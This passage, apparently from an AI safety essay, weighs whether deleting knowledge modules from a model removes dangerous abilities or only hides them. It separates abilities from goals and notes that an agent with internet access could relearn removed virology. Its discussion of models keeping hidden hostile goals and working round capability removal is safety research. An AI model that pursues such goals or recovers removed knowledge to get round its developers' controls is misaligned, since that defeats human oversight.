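One objection is that the procedure needs labeled text, and many dangerous abilities don't come with a label. A program can separate articles about viruses from articles about cathedrals, but it can't easily pick out the text that teaches persuasion, deception or planning, because novels, histories and business reports all teach them. These abilities also draw on the general reasoning that makes the model useful. A network that reasons well enough might also rebuild part of a missing subject from related ones. Shilov and colleagues' network kept some knowledge of medicine and chemistry after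 losing its biology, and in a much larger model that knowledge could be enough to work out some of the missing biology.

Sceptics can argue that deleting modules only makes a less knowledgeable version of the same agent. In their view, the danger comes mostly from the model's reasoning, shared workspace and dispositions, which it uses for every subject. Their best evidence is Betley's experiment, in which training a model on code changed how it spoke about human beings.

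There are two good answers to this. An agent without knowledge of virology is less able to help make a virus. A disposition that affects every subject may also be easier to remove than one scattered through the network, as Soligo and Turner's single direction suggests. Neither answer rules out goals in the remaining parts, but the sceptics' evidence doesn't establish them either. A model can give hostile answers by imitating a hostile character, without having any aim that lasts beyond the conversation.

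### Removing an ability and removing a goal

Developers can check whether they have removed an ability by giving the model tasks that need it and then trying to teach the model that ability again. A goal needs a different test, because a system can have a goal without the means to achieve it. Someone who wants to poison a rival but has forgotten all their chemistry can buy a textbook or hire a chemist. Losing the ability makes them safer in one sense, but they still aim to poison the rival.

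To test whether a particular part of a system holds a goal, researchers would have to remove that part, give the system new ways to pursue the goal, and see whether it uses them. Accuracy on exam questions doesn't measure this. The removal might also seem to work if the system had lost only the skill to pursue the goal and would pursue it again once someone supplied a tool.

The two kinds of separation affect each other. Shilov and colleagues mention that a user can supply the knowledge removed from a model. This weakness matters most when the system can find the knowledge itself. A model that answers one question and stops will not look up the virology that its developers removed, but an agent with internet access and a long project might find it along the way, even without a hidden module. Removing knowledge therefore protects better in the bounded-task systems that Drexler had in mind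 than in the persistent agents that worry Ngo.

Some designers can probably remove a goal directly, such as one of the four needs of Dulberg and colleagues' agent. Cloud and colleagues also used gradient routing to make different modules of a small simulated agent responsible for different behaviors. In both cases the researchers knew which behaviors to separate and could tell during training which one the agent was showing. Developers of a language model trained on a single reward for finished work would first have to find out what goals it was learning, and those goals may not be apparent at any point in training.
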